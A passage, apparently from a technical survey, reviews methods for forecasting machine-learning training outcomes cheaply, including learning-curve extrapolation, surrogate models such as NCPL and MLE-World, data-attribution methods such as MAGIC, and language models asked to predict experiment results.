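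The early part of such a curve contains little information about the ceiling. For example, two runs might both start at 20 per cent, with B equal to 1, but one has a ceiling of 60 per cent and reaches its midpoint at 10,000 GPU-hours, while the other has a ceiling of 100 per cent and reaches its midpoint at 21,500. Both would have a success rate of 25 per cent after 1,500 GPU-hours. Their rates would be 29 and 30 per cent after 3,000, and 52 and 72 per cent after 40,000. With realistic noise, nobody could tell the runs apart at 3,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours when they fit the curve, so a useful fit needs a substantial stretch of training beyond that point.

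*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested this curve and a simpler one, in which every doubling of compute adds the same amount. Most projects stop long before the plateau, so the simpler curve may do just as well in that range. Both curves fitted the observed part of training almost perfectly, with an average R² above 0.99. Their extrapolations were highly reliable for mathematics and for average scores, but only up to twice the compute used for the fit, and they varied more on coding and planning. The ladder for OLMo 2 extrapolated much further, to a 7-billion-parameter target that used about 80 times as much compute as the largest small run.

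### Extending a learning curve

Forecasting from the start of a run has an advantage over forecasting from smaller models, because the early results come from a model with the actual size, data and seed. The forecaster extends the learning curve, which tracks a score or loss during training. Accuracy commonly follows a curve of the form c − a/t^α, where c is the ceiling and t is the number of epochs, or passes through the training data. With c = 0.9, a = 0.5 and α = 0.5, accuracy is 40 per cent after the first epoch, 74 per cent after the tenth and 85 per cent after the hundredth. A curve that approaches a lower ceiling faster could pass close to the same first ten points, so a sensible forecast gives a range.

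A Bayesian forecaster starts from a large population of possible learning curves, gives more weight to those that fit the observed part of the run, and uses the spread of their later values as the forecast. Doing this separately for each run by random sampling is slow. In *Efficient Bayesian Learning Curve Extrapolation using Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Adriaensen, Müller and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer, LC-PFN, to make the forecast in one pass. They generated 10 million artificial curves by mixing three standard shapes and adding noise, and trained the network to predict the later part of each curve from the earlier part. LC-PFN took less than a tenth of a second per forecast, while the best version of the sampling method took over 100 seconds and was slightly less accurate on artificial curves.

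Adriaensen and colleagues used the forecasts on real curves to decide when to stop a run. Their rule stops a run when it has no more than a 5 per cent chance of beating the best model so far. On 45 of 53 datasets, this found good models between two and six times as fast as training every run to the end. It failed on all three tasks from NAS-Bench-201, a benchmark of image classifiers, where accuracy rises slowly at first and then faster. None of the artificial curves had that shape, and a forecaster of this kind can only predict the sorts of curve its designers included.

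### Five epochs of measurements

Developers can record more than the loss. For *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026) collected data from 23,788 training runs of small image classifiers, each lasting at most 15 epochs. They used three types of network and two image datasets, and varied four settings, including the learning rate and batch size. For each epoch they recorded the loss, the training accuracy, how closely the gradients of different batches agreed in direction, and how much the weights had grown. They also measured the number of inactive neurons once, early in training.

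A standard statistical model predicted the final test accuracy of new configurations from their settings and first five epochs, with an R² between 0.92 and 0.99 depending on the network and the image dataset. For one network trained on CIFAR-10, a single epoch was enough for an R² of about 0.94. Adding gradient and weight measurements to the loss and accuracy curves raised R² in every case, but only by 0.005 to 0.06.

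The high R² partly reflects how different the runs were. The learning rates ranged from low to high enough to ruin training, so for that CIFAR-10 network, a forecast of the average accuracy every time would have missed by 27 points. The actual forecasts missed by 3.2 points on average. That is accurate enough to rule out a very bad setting, but it would not help much in choosing between two good ones, because the error is several times the spread that Jordan found between seeds on the same images, even in short runs. Naik and colleagues also note that some of their test configurations are probably close to ones used to build the predictor, which would make the task easier.

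Predictors applied to a different image dataset were useful only for ranking. One built on CIFAR-10 was off by 31 points on a dataset of clothing images, mostly because accuracy is generally higher on that dataset. But across all transfers between the two datasets, the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was between 0.52 and 0.89.

### Language models and the first fifth of a run

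Curve fitting doesn't use other information a researcher would consider, such as the code and the planned learning rate. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can use this information. (This is a different Zhao from the one whose team trained small models to add.) Its benchmark, TEA LEAVES, contains 682 real training runs of language models, with 150 each from pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and another 232 that members of the public had uploaded to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models.

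For most runs, the forecaster receives ten averages covering the first 20 per cent of the run, along with the run's settings, a description and parts of the code. It predicts the curve at eight later points, from 30 per cent of the run to its end. Zhao and colleagues divide the forecaster's error on each run by the error from simply repeating the last observed value. The skill score is 1 minus the geometric mean of these ratios. For example, if repeating the last value misses two runs by 0.20 each and a forecaster misses them by 0.05 and 0.20, the ratios are 0.25 and 1. Their geometric mean is √(0.25 × 1) = 0.5, so the skill score is 0.5. A perfect forecaster would score 1, and one that does worse than repeating the last value scores below zero.

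The table gives the highest score among 11 language models for each kind of run. The curve-fitting scores are from LC-PFN, except on rewards, where the score is from the best fitter in the main comparison.

| Kind of run | Best language model | Curve fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (loss) | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning (loss) | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Reinforcement learning (mostly rewards) | 0.43 | 0.13 |
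| Public uploads (mixed) | 0.31 | 0.07 |

With pretraining and fine-tuning combined, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.66 and LC-PFN scored 0.62. GPT-5.6 Sol also had the settings and the code, but its lead was small and came entirely from fine-tuning. There was no difference between them on the pretraining runs that both had answered. Once a smooth loss curve is under way, its shape provides most of the information needed to predict the rest.

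Language models have a clearer advantage on reward curves, which are so noisy that repeating the last value is hard to beat. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 0.43 on them, and about a third of its lead came from reading the description and code. However, the same information lowered its score on fine-tuning and barely changed GPT-5.6 Sol's score on rewards. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on fine-tuning but scored −0.15 on rewards, so a model that predicts one kind of curve well may predict another poorly.

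Every method did much worse on the public uploads. Their logs are sparser, with about 7 measurements in each stretch compared with 59 in the curated runs. When the researchers removed measurements from the curated runs and added noise to match the uploads, even the best curve chosen in hindsight lost almost as much accuracy as it did on the real uploads. Missing descriptions don't seem to explain the drop, because removing or adding text barely changed the errors.

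The language models may have seen some of these public runs during training, but a further test on 129 later runs from new owners makes it unlikely that memory explains most of their success. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both scored 0.74 on these runs, against 0.64 for LC-PFN. A simple statistical model trained on past runs scored slightly higher, at 0.76. The best smooth curve fitted to each complete run scored 0.90, which suggests how much of the remaining error is noise.

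Zhao and colleagues also gave the models two completed curves and two sets of settings from the same group of experiments, and asked them to match each curve to its settings. The strongest models were right 82 to 86 per cent of the time. When the researchers instead used the models' own forecasts to match settings to curves, accuracy was close to chance. Recognising a setting's effect after the fact is evidently easier than predicting its size.

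### Failing runs

A forecaster could save a developer a lot of money by noticing early that a run will collapse. Zhao and colleagues took 100 runs that eventually failed and 200 similar healthy ones, and measured how often a predictor rated a failing run as riskier than a healthy one. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The best language models scored 73 per cent when the predictions were made 2 per cent of the planned training before the failure, and 61 to 67 per cent when they were made 10 per cent before it. LC-PFN stayed at chance, as did NCPL, a predictor trained on past runs.

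A practical alarm also has to avoid stopping healthy runs. With one false alarm allowed for every five healthy runs, the best general method caught 41 per cent of the failures. One simple threshold did better, but it used the same measurement that had defined 38 of the failures.

Naik and colleagues report a figure above 99 per cent for a similar comparison, but their task was easier. Most of the failed runs in their study ended with low accuracy, often because of settings that the predictor could see, and the predictor had data from a third of each run. The failures it missed, 19 of 289 in one held-out set, mainly looked normal for five epochs and then stalled or collapsed. These are the cases most like those in TEA LEAVES. Zhao and colleagues suggest that gradients, saved versions of the model and samples of its output might give earlier warning than the logged curve, but they have not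 tested this.

### A change that the curve does not yet show

Extending a curve cannot predict the effect of a change that comes after the observed part. To test this, Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small language models with 124 million parameters each. In half of them, the code stopped updating the embeddings, the weights that turn tokens into lists of numbers, from step 150 onwards. The observed curves covered only the first 20 per cent of training, which ended before this change, so they contained no trace of it. The researchers formed 36 pairs of runs that differed only in this change and asked which run in each pair would finish with the lower loss.

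GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were right about all 36 pairs, while choosing the run that was ahead at the time was right for 46 per cent. This shows that a language model can use information other than the curve. But all 36 pairs test the same change, and it is a fairly safe guess that a network does worse when part of it stops learning. That guess would have been right for every pair, because the change raised the loss by 0.116 on average, far more than the variation between seeds, which had a standard deviation of 0.006 in a controlled experiment by the same team. GPT-5.6 Sol also estimated the size of the effect at 0.098, which is more impressive than getting the ranking right.

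The same models also differed in the length of the cooldown, the final phase in which the learning rate falls. Claude Opus 5 was correct on 73 per cent of 33 such pairs, compared with 45 per cent for choosing the current leader. The direction of the cooldown's effect is less obvious, so this result may be a better guide to how well such forecasts would do on ordinary design choices.

### Choosing which run to finish

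When developers search for good settings, they often start many runs and finish only a few. Zhao and colleagues replayed ten groups of pretraining runs, 85 runs in all, as if a developer had trained each run for 20 per cent of its planned length and then continued only the most promising. If the developer continues m of n runs, the share of the full budget used is

0.2 + 0.8 × m/n

With eight runs, continuing four of them uses 60 per cent of the budget, continuing two uses 40 per cent, and continuing one uses 30 per cent.

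When GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts were used to pick one run in each group to continue, the difference between that run's loss and the best was on average within 1 per cent of the gap between the best and worst runs in the group. Continuing the runs with the lowest loss so far would have required keeping a quarter of the runs in one collection and half in the other to do as well. The forecasts therefore saved 33.5 and 42.6 per cent of the training budget. Ten groups is a small sample, and the forecasts gave no such advantage in fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

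Relevant results from other runs improved the forecasts more than extra work on each answer did. GPT-5.6 Sol's error on loss curves fell by 39 per cent when its prompt also included the complete curves of three similar runs from a database of 1,726. Three random runs made almost no difference. Giving the models a programming environment and literature search cost up to 18 times as much as a single answer and raised the skill score by at most 0.11.

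### The training that still has to happen

All of these methods still require some training. They replace a large run with smaller ones, or a full run with its beginning.

| Method | Training that still takes place |
|---|---|
| Ladder of small models, for OLMo 2 | Just under 1 per cent of the compute of the large runs |
| First epochs of an image classifier | A third of each run |
| TEA LEAVES | A fifth of each run |
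| Reinforcement learning, within the reliable range | At least half of the run |

A ladder uses 1 per cent of the large runs' compute, but it covers only one recipe. Bhagia and colleagues gave their small models the same data mixture and general design as the large ones, so a developer who wanted equally detailed forecasts for 25 mixtures would need 25 ladders, which together would use a quarter of the large runs' compute. In the replayed experiments, even a perfect forecaster would have used at least 20 per cent of the budget, because it needed results from the start of every run.

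An Oracle that cannot run anything could use ladders that other people have already trained, but a new recipe generally needs new small runs. In principle, the Oracle could emulate these runs internally and extrapolate from the results. If emulation takes five times the compute of training, as in the rough count for TinT, emulating a ladder that uses 1 per cent of the large run's compute would take about 5 per cent of it. The number of sequential steps is a harder problem. The shortest run in the OLMo 2 ladder takes 7,272 updates, and a single pass through a current language model has room for only a handful of updates.

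## Surrogate models fitted to past runs

Ladders and partial runs need some new training for every new recipe. A surrogate model is fitted to runs that have already finished, so it can predict a new run without any further training. Its predictions are often accurate for runs similar to those it was fitted to, but less accurate, sometimes much less, for runs unlike them.

Suppose we have n finished runs with descriptions c₁ to cₙ and results r₁ to rₙ. Fitting a surrogate usually means choosing a function g that makes the total squared error small:

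Σ (g(cᵢ) − rᵢ)²

The predicted result of a new run with description c is then g(c). The description can be a network design, a list of settings, a set of training examples, or a whole program. The result can be a score, the trained model's output on one input, or its weights.

### When a surrogate pays for itself

Most of the cost of a surrogate comes before its first prediction. If a training run costs R, fitting costs F and each prediction costs p, then q predictions cost nR + F + qp in total, while q actual runs cost qR. The surrogate is cheaper once q exceeds

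(nR + F)/(R − p)

If a training run takes 10 GPU-hours, collecting 200 runs and spending 40 GPU-hours fitting a surrogate to them takes 2,040 GPU-hours. If each prediction then takes 0.01 GPU-hours, the surrogate uses less compute in total than training from the 205th prediction onward. If someone else has already published the 200 runs, the developer only has to fit the surrogate, and it uses less compute from the fifth prediction.

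A prediction is rarely as good as a run, so a more realistic plan is to screen many candidates and train the most promising. Screening 1,000 candidates and training the best 20 would take 2,040 + 10 + 200 = 2,250 GPU-hours, compared with 10,000 for training all 1,000.

### A benchmark made of predictions

Neural architecture search, the automated search for good network designs, was an early use of surrogate models. Comparing two search methods fairly can take thousands of training runs, so researchers built tables that list the score of every design in a small collection. A search method can then look up scores instead of training networks. But nobody can fill in such a table for a large collection, and results from small ones can mislead. *Surrogate NAS Benchmarks* (2020) reports that local search, which keeps making small changes to its best design so far, looked promising on the tables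 but not in realistic collections.

That paper replaced the table with a surrogate called NAS-Bench-301. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) reports that the surrogate's developers trained about 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 and fitted models that predict a design's accuracy. *Multi-conditioned Graph Diffusion for Neural Architecture Search* (2024) gives the collection's size as 10¹⁸ designs, or roughly 17 trillion for each trained network. A prediction needs only an ordinary processor.

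Which designs were trained matters when the record is so sparse. *On Redundancy and Diversity in Cell-based Neural Architecture Search* (2022) lists where the designs came from, including random search, evolutionary methods and reinforcement learning, so the record covers the sorts of design that real search methods visit. Search methods running on the surrogate also progressed much as they did with real training.

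*Surrogate NAS Benchmarks* reports that a surrogate can predict a design's true performance better than a table of past results can. A table entry from a single run includes that run's random variation, which a surrogate partly averages out across similar designs.

All of this holds for one family of designs, trained in one way on one set of small photographs. *On Redundancy and Diversity in Cell-based Neural Architecture Search* used XGBoost, a surrogate that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and trees extrapolate badly. If the deepest network in a record has 20 layers, a tree can separate networks with more than 15 layers from shallower ones, but it has no basis for treating 40 layers differently from 20.

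### Correcting a scaling law

One remedy is to let a scaling law handle the extrapolation and use the surrogate only for what the law leaves out. Zhang, Wen and Ma (2026), in *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz*, did this for the pretraining of language models. A scaling law based only on parameters N and training tokens D gives the same forecast for a run with a good learning rate and a run with a terrible one. Their surrogate, NCPL, predicts the difference between the actual loss P and the law's forecast:

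y = P − (E + A/N^α + B/D^β)

They fitted the law to the best run at each combination of model size and data, so y is mostly the penalty for imperfect settings. In one of their examples, a model with 268 million parameters, trained with a learning rate of 0.000977 and a batch size of 960, has a y of 0.0235. If the law forecast a loss of 2.700, a perfect surrogate would raise the forecast to 2.7235.

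NCPL is a language model, Alibaba's 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, fine-tuned to take a list of settings and output a number. The training runs used to fit and test it came from two public projects. Marin compared optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes, and StepLaw varied the learning rate and batch size. Zhang and colleagues fitted NCPL to 3,225 runs of models with up to 430 million parameters, then tested it on other runs in that size range and on 1,109 runs of larger models, with up to 1.2 billion parameters. The table gives the average error in the predicted loss.

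| Runs tested | NCPL | XGBoost | Scaling law alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marin, familiar sizes | 0.0109 | 0.0188 | 0.0566 |
| Marin, larger models | 0.0168 | 0.0325 | 0.0240 |
| StepLaw, familiar sizes | 0.0097 | 0.0095 | 0.0704 |
| StepLaw, larger models | 0.0223 | 0.0246 | 0.0440 |

Both surrogates are far more accurate than the law at familiar sizes. On Marin's larger models, XGBoost predicts the loss less accurately than the law, although it did three times better at familiar sizes. It still ranks those larger runs better, with a Spearman correlation of 0.92 compared with 0.77 for the law. XGBoost could therefore still be used there to choose the better of two settings, but it should not be used to predict the loss itself.

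NCPL's errors also grow on larger models, and they are systematic. When Zhang and colleagues used it to choose settings, it tended to recommend learning rates that were too high for the models furthest from the runs it was fitted to. The researchers suspect it carries over a pattern from small models, which work best with higher rates. Its choices were still about as good as those of a formula designed for choosing settings.

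NCPL also captured an interaction between weight decay and the choice of optimiser that a simple formula would miss. Weight decay, a setting that continually shrinks the weights, harms models trained with the AdamW optimiser if it is too strong, but helps those trained with Lion. NCPL predicted this correctly for models larger than any in its record, though the record contained both optimisers at smaller sizes.

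Zhang and colleagues do not expect NCPL to work for a completely new architecture or dataset. Their record contains only two choices of training data and no mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. They suggest continuing to train NCPL on a few runs from the new setting, which may take fewer runs than fitting a new scaling law. They also removed runs from the record that were unstable or had ended by accident, which may help explain why NCPL did no better than chance at spotting failing runs in the TEA LEAVES tests.

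### Reading a whole program

A program can describe any experiment, including changes that the designers of a list of settings didn't think of. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a 4-billion-parameter language model to predict what a machine-learning program will print when it runs, including error messages, training logs and the score on held-back data. The model receives the code and a summary of the data, the installed software and the time limit.

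The record consists of 497,056 programs that AI agents wrote for 17 data-science competitions, such as identifying dog breeds or predicting taxi fares. More than half of the programs crashed, and another 7 per cent ran out of time. Ko and colleagues kept these failures because agents most need predictions for programs that may not work.

They tested the model on 1,700 further programs for the same 17 tasks, after removing near-copies of programs in the record. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions. A predicted score counted as correct if it was within 5 per cent of the real one, and another language model judged whether the predicted printout matched the real one.

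| Predictor | Printout | Type of error, or none | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-World | 77.9 | 86.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, prompted | 41.1 | 57.2 | 18.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, prompted | 17.8 | 27.5 | 16.3 |
| Copying the most similar past program | 28.0 | 41.1 | 55.6 |
| Giving the typical result for the task | not applicable | 34.2 | 55.2 |

The last row is a baseline that ignores the program and predicts the task's median score. It is within 5 per cent more than half the time. The prompted models are much larger than MLE-World but saw no past results for these tasks, so their low scores mostly show how much those results help.

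Many of the correct predictions have little to do with training. Only 525 of the 1,700 test programs finished normally. MLE-World identified every syntax error, which can be done by reading the code. It was weakest on programs that ran out of time, where it had to estimate how long training would take.

In a separate experiment, nearly all the benefit of MLE-World's predictions came from avoiding broken programs rather than from predicting scores. Ko and colleagues took 153 points in the agents' work, generated four candidate programs at each, ran them all, and ranked each result against the human entrants in the competition. Choosing a candidate at random gave an average percentile of 10.9, with failed programs counted as zero. Choosing at random among the programs that MLE-World predicted would work gave 16.4. Choosing the one with the best predicted score gave 17.1, but the further gain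 of 0.7 points is smaller than its standard error.

### What the predictions cost

Ko and colleagues state that MLE-World uses 13 to 1,061 times less GPU time than the prompted language models. That is not the saving over running the programs. (One passage multiplies the ratio by a further 1,000, but the introduction and conclusion do not, so the extra factor is probably a typing error.)

One prediction takes roughly 3 × 10¹³ FLOP, assuming 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a typical input of about 3,400 tokens and a typical output of 160. A modern chip running at full speed can do that in a fraction of a second, though writing the output token by token takes longer. Among the test programs used to tune the system, those that MLE-World predicted would succeed ran for a median of 115 seconds, and those it predicted would crash ran for a median of 3 seconds. Correctly predicting a crash therefore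 saves very little running time on its own.

The initial setup takes much more computation. Fine-tuning took 43 hours on eight GPUs, or about 340 GPU-hours. The study's ordinary agent runs about 145 programs in an eight-hour session, so collecting half a million programs is equivalent to more than 3,000 sessions. Few developers would pay for that to solve 17 competition tasks. The approach makes more sense for a company whose agents produce such logs anyway.

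### Unfamiliar tasks, and predicting only the winner

Ko and colleagues also tried three tasks that were missing from the record. The model's share of matching printouts fell from 77.9 to 53.3 per cent, which was still better than DeepSeek's 42.1. DeepSeek was slightly better at predicting the type of error, at 63.7 per cent against 60.3. The share of correct score predictions fell from 78.1 to 44.7 per cent, but this last figure is uncertain because few of these programs produced a score. The model seems to have learned a good deal about common programming mistakes that applies to any task, but less about how well a method will do on unfamiliar data.

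MLE-World gives a probability for each type of error, and on familiar tasks its predictions were more often correct when the top probability was high. Agents that ran a program only when this probability was low, or when MLE-World predicted a new best score, spent 30 to 40 per cent less time on execution without a clear loss of quality. Ko and colleagues did not test whether these probabilities are as reliable on new tasks.

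*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) argues for training a model directly to predict which of two programs will score higher, rather than to predict their whole logs. An agent choosing between the programs needs to know only which will score higher, and the paper finds that predictions of execution identify the better program in only about 60 per cent of pairs, where guessing would be right in 50. It also proves that a predictor fitted to whole logs can prefer the worse program every time. A log may contain hundreds of words about loading data and only one number that decides the comparison, so a predictor can match the log closely and still get that number wrong.

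A weak surrogate can do harm, as in the same paper, where a quick selector that was right on 56 per cent of pairs lowered the final scores of all three agents tested. The agents with MLE-World had higher average results than the agent without it, but for most of the five ways of using the predictions, the gain was not much larger than its uncertainty. These findings are compatible if a full printout mainly helps an agent repair broken programs, while choosing between two working programs requires a predictor built for that purpose. *DSWorld* predicts only the results of single steps in a data analysis, and reports that this makes agents' searches 3 to 6 times faster.

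### Which examples were in the training set

Some questions concern the training data and not the program. A developer may want to know how a model would have turned out without a certain group of examples. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, fitted surrogates for this purpose. Each one predicts the output for a single image from a list of the training examples that were included:

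g(S) = θ₀ + Σ θᵢ, summed over the examples i in the training set S

The output is a margin, which is the trained network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class, so a negative margin means a wrong answer. Suppose that, for a photograph of a cat, θ₀ is 0.2, a similar cat in the training data has a θ of 0.5, and a cat-like dog has a θ of −0.6. With both examples included, the predicted margin is 0.2 + 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.1, so the network is predicted to classify the photograph correctly. Without the similar cat, the predicted margin is −0.4, so the network is predicted to misclassify it.

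To fit the values of θ, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 small image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10. They recorded every network's margin on every image, so the same runs could be used to fit 60,000 surrogates, one for each CIFAR-10 image. Each network took 17 seconds to train, or about 1,400 GPU-hours in total. The fitting penalises non-zero values of θ, since most training images should have no effect on the margin for a given image.

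For new random halves of the data, the correlation between the predictions and the average margin over repeated runs was above 0.99, even though training is complicated and the formula only adds up numbers. This result is for the average over seeds, so random variation between seeds still limits how accurately the formula can predict any single run.

The predictions were also useful for training sets that were not random. Ilyas and colleagues used the surrogates to find the most important training images for each test image. For about half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 chosen images out of 50,000 was enough to make the model misclassify the test image. A surrogate of this type can't be applied to an example outside the original collection, because it uses only the presence or absence of each image, not its content, and has no θ for a new photograph.

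### Following the effect through one run

Training hundreds of thousands of networks is out of the question for a large model. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, need only one run and some further computation. They give each training example i an importance aᵢ, which multiplies its loss during training. An ordinary run sets every importance to 1, and removing an example sets its importance to 0. If f is the trained model's loss on one test input, then

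f(a) ≈ f(1) + Σ (∂f/∂aᵢ)(aᵢ − 1)

where f(1) is the loss after the ordinary run. The slopes ∂f/∂aᵢ measure how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each example's importance.

The earlier two-point least-squares problem, with inputs of 1 and 3 and answers of 3 and 5, shows when this approximation works. With importances a₁ and a₂, the best weight is

w* = (3a₁ + 15a₂)/(a₁ + 9a₂)

With both importances at 1, the weight is 1.8, and the slopes are 0.12 for a₁ and −0.12 for a₂. The linear estimate of the weight after removing the first example is therefore 1.68, close to the true value of 1.67. For removing the second, the estimate is 1.92, but the true value is 3. The second example largely determines the weight, so removing it causes too large a change for a linear estimate to be accurate.

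A deep network has no formula for w*, so MAGIC gets the slopes by working backwards through the training run from the last step to the first. At each step, it computes how that step passed on the influence of the examples in its batch. Storing the model after every step would take far too much memory, so the method saves only a few versions and recomputes the steps between them. In practice, computing the slopes for one test input takes 3 to 5 times as much compute as training the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out that this one calculation gives predictions for every possible subset of the training data.

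Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random groups of examples and retraining with the same seed. With 1 per cent of the data removed, the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a Google language model. The best earlier methods reached 0.25 on the classifier and did no better than guessing on Gemma. MAGIC's accuracy declined as they increased the share of data removed, up to 20 per cent, as the two-point example would suggest.

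Because the seed is fixed, these predictions are about one particular run and its response to particular inputs, which comes close to predicting an exact outcome. Changing a single starting weight can change where a run ends up, so Ilyas and Engstrom have to choose training procedures in which small changes have steady effects. Many standard procedures do not qualify. One remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, which fits the rapid fading of sensitivity that Kwok and colleagues measured. However, this leaves the effect of the data used in those first steps unknown.

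The compute needed grows with the number of test inputs, since each needs its own slopes. A thousand inputs would take as much compute as 3,000 to 5,000 training runs. Researchers can avoid this by computing slopes for a single overall measure. *GUILD* (2026) does this in imitation learning, where a model learns to act from recorded demonstrations, to estimate which demonstrations most improve performance on the intended task. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) uses the same kind of slopes to select training data for models with up to 2 billion parameters, and also to alter training data to make the resulting model less accurate.

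MAGIC requires a completed training run, and its predictions hold only for small changes to that run. A developer who has trained a model can use it to predict what a slightly different dataset would have done, but a safety researcher with a new kind of training data would first have to complete a run that includes that data.

### Predicting the weights themselves

A hypernetwork is a neural network whose output is the weights of another network. GHN-2, which Knyazev and colleagues published in 2021, takes a diagram of a network's design and produces all its weights in less than a second. It produced 24 million weights for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier that was not among the designs it trained on. The resulting network classified about 60 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with well above 90 per cent after ordinary training. GHN-3, the 2023 successor to GHN-2, produces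 weights for the larger ImageNet task, and its developers recommend them mainly as a starting point that shortens ordinary training.

A small correction to an existing model is easier to produce than a whole model. Developers often fine-tune a language model by keeping its weights fixed and training an adapter, a compact set of numbers that modifies them. In the common LoRA method, the change to each weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 change takes about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

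Text-to-LoRA, which Charakorn and colleagues at Sakana AI released in 2025, generates an adapter from a written description of a task. On nine tasks for which it had seen finished adapters, its adapters performed about as well as the originals. They also improved the model on tasks Text-to-LoRA had not seen, though generally less than adapters trained on those tasks did. Drag-and-Drop LLMs, by Liang and colleagues in the same year, generates adapters from a handful of sample questions without answers. They report up to 12,000 times less overhead than full fine-tuning, and average gains of up to 30 per cent on unseen tests over adapters trained on other tasks. That is a much weaker baseline than adapters trained on the task itself.

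These systems can replace some training runs without predicting them. Many different adapters can perform the same task, and a generator only has to produce one of them. GHN-2's developers trained it to produce weights with a low loss rather than to match finished weights. That is enough for a developer who wants a usable model quickly. But a safety researcher who wants to know whether fine-tuning on certain data would make a model dishonest needs to see the side effects of that training, and a generated adapter may lack them even if it has the same test score.

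## Language models asked to forecast experiments

Ko and colleagues needed half a million finished programs to train a model that predicts a program's output without running it. A general language model can attempt a forecast without such a collection, because its training text includes a great deal about machine learning. Researchers describe a proposed experiment in the prompt and ask which option will perform best or what the score will be. Forecasts from the best models now explain about half of the variation in outcomes on small problems. Showing a model the results of similar experiments improved its forecasts much more than having it reason for longer in the only study that compared the two.

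### Pairs of published ideas

The earliest of these trials, *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two methods for getting around a language model's safety training. The predictor read summaries of both ideas, without their results, and picked the one it expected to have won on more of the paper's benchmarks. The researchers asked about each pair twice, once in each order, and counted the answer as correct only if it was right both times.

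On a test set of 1,585 pairs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was right about 52 per cent of the time, and reasoning models such as o3 did about as well. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs raised its accuracy to 77 per cent. The same fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the older GPT-3.5 Turbo only from 45.0 to 53.7 per cent, so the pairs probably contain no simple cue that any model could learn.

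The scoring rule makes the untuned models look worse than they may be. Suppose a model contradicts itself on 20 per cent of the pairs and gets 65 per cent of the others right. Its score is 0.8 × 65 per cent, or 52 per cent, although its consistent answers are much better than guesses. Guessing at random, separately for each order, would score only 25 per cent.

Papers seldom report that their own new method lost, so a predictor could do well just by picking the newer idea. The researchers therefore split the test pairs by whether the newer idea had won, and accuracy was similar in both groups. They also added the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas, which made little difference. They then had a language model suggest 289 other features that might reveal the winner, such as more advanced mathematics. Accuracy averaged 81.3 per cent on pairs where the winner had more of the feature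 and 68.5 per cent on pairs where it did not. The fine-tuned model is somewhat biased towards complex and specialised ideas, but this doesn't explain most of its success.

The researchers also recruited 25 experts in language processing. Five experts judged each of 45 pairs, spending about nine minutes on each judgement. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9 per cent), while the fine-tuned model, helped by a search of older papers, was right on 29 (64.4 per cent). Using only the most accurate expert on each topic, chosen after the fact, gave 27 correct pairs (60.0 per cent). The system's lead over the best experts was therefore only two pairs, but the comparison does show that experts find such predictions very hard.

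A final test used unpublished ideas for prompting language models. Other researchers had already implemented them, spending an average of 103 hours on each. The system picked the winner in 21 of 33 comparisons between a new idea and a baseline, or 63.6 per cent. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8 per cent of the time, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

### Pairs of working programs

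Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, gave language models complete programs rather than summaries of ideas, which leave out many details that affect the result. They took 895 programs that AI agents had written for 26 data-science tasks and formed 18,438 pairs, each containing two programs for the same task. Without special training, DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the better program in 61.5 per cent of the pairs and GPT-5.1 in 58.8 per cent. Always choosing the more complex program was right in 50.8 per cent.

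DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted more accurately when it was given information about the data. With only the task description and the code, it was right in 56.7 per cent of pairs. Adding a written report on the dataset, which included details such as the presence of a rare class, raised this to 61.3 per cent. Adding unrelated background information instead gave 56.8 per cent, so the gain came from facts about the dataset rather than from a longer prompt.

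The same model was much less useful for longer lists. It picked the best of five programs 31.1 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The Spearman correlation between its rankings and the true order stayed between 0.22 and 0.25.

Even running both programs doesn't always show which is better. A program normally reports its score on validation data held back from training, but the final result depends on a hidden test set. Zheng and colleagues found that the program with the higher validation score also had the higher test score in only 72.2 per cent of pairs. That is 22.2 points better than guessing, while the forecasts were 11.5 points better, about half as much. A very good forecast of a program's average result might exceed 72.2 per cent, which the researchers regard as an indirect ceiling, because such a forecast would avoid the luck in a validation score.

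Zheng and colleagues also used the forecasts in an agent that writes ten candidate programs and runs only the one predicted to do best. On five scientific tasks, it reached its best results about six times as fast as an agent that ran its candidates, and its final results were slightly better. Each agent had only three attempts per task, so the size of the speed-up is uncertain.

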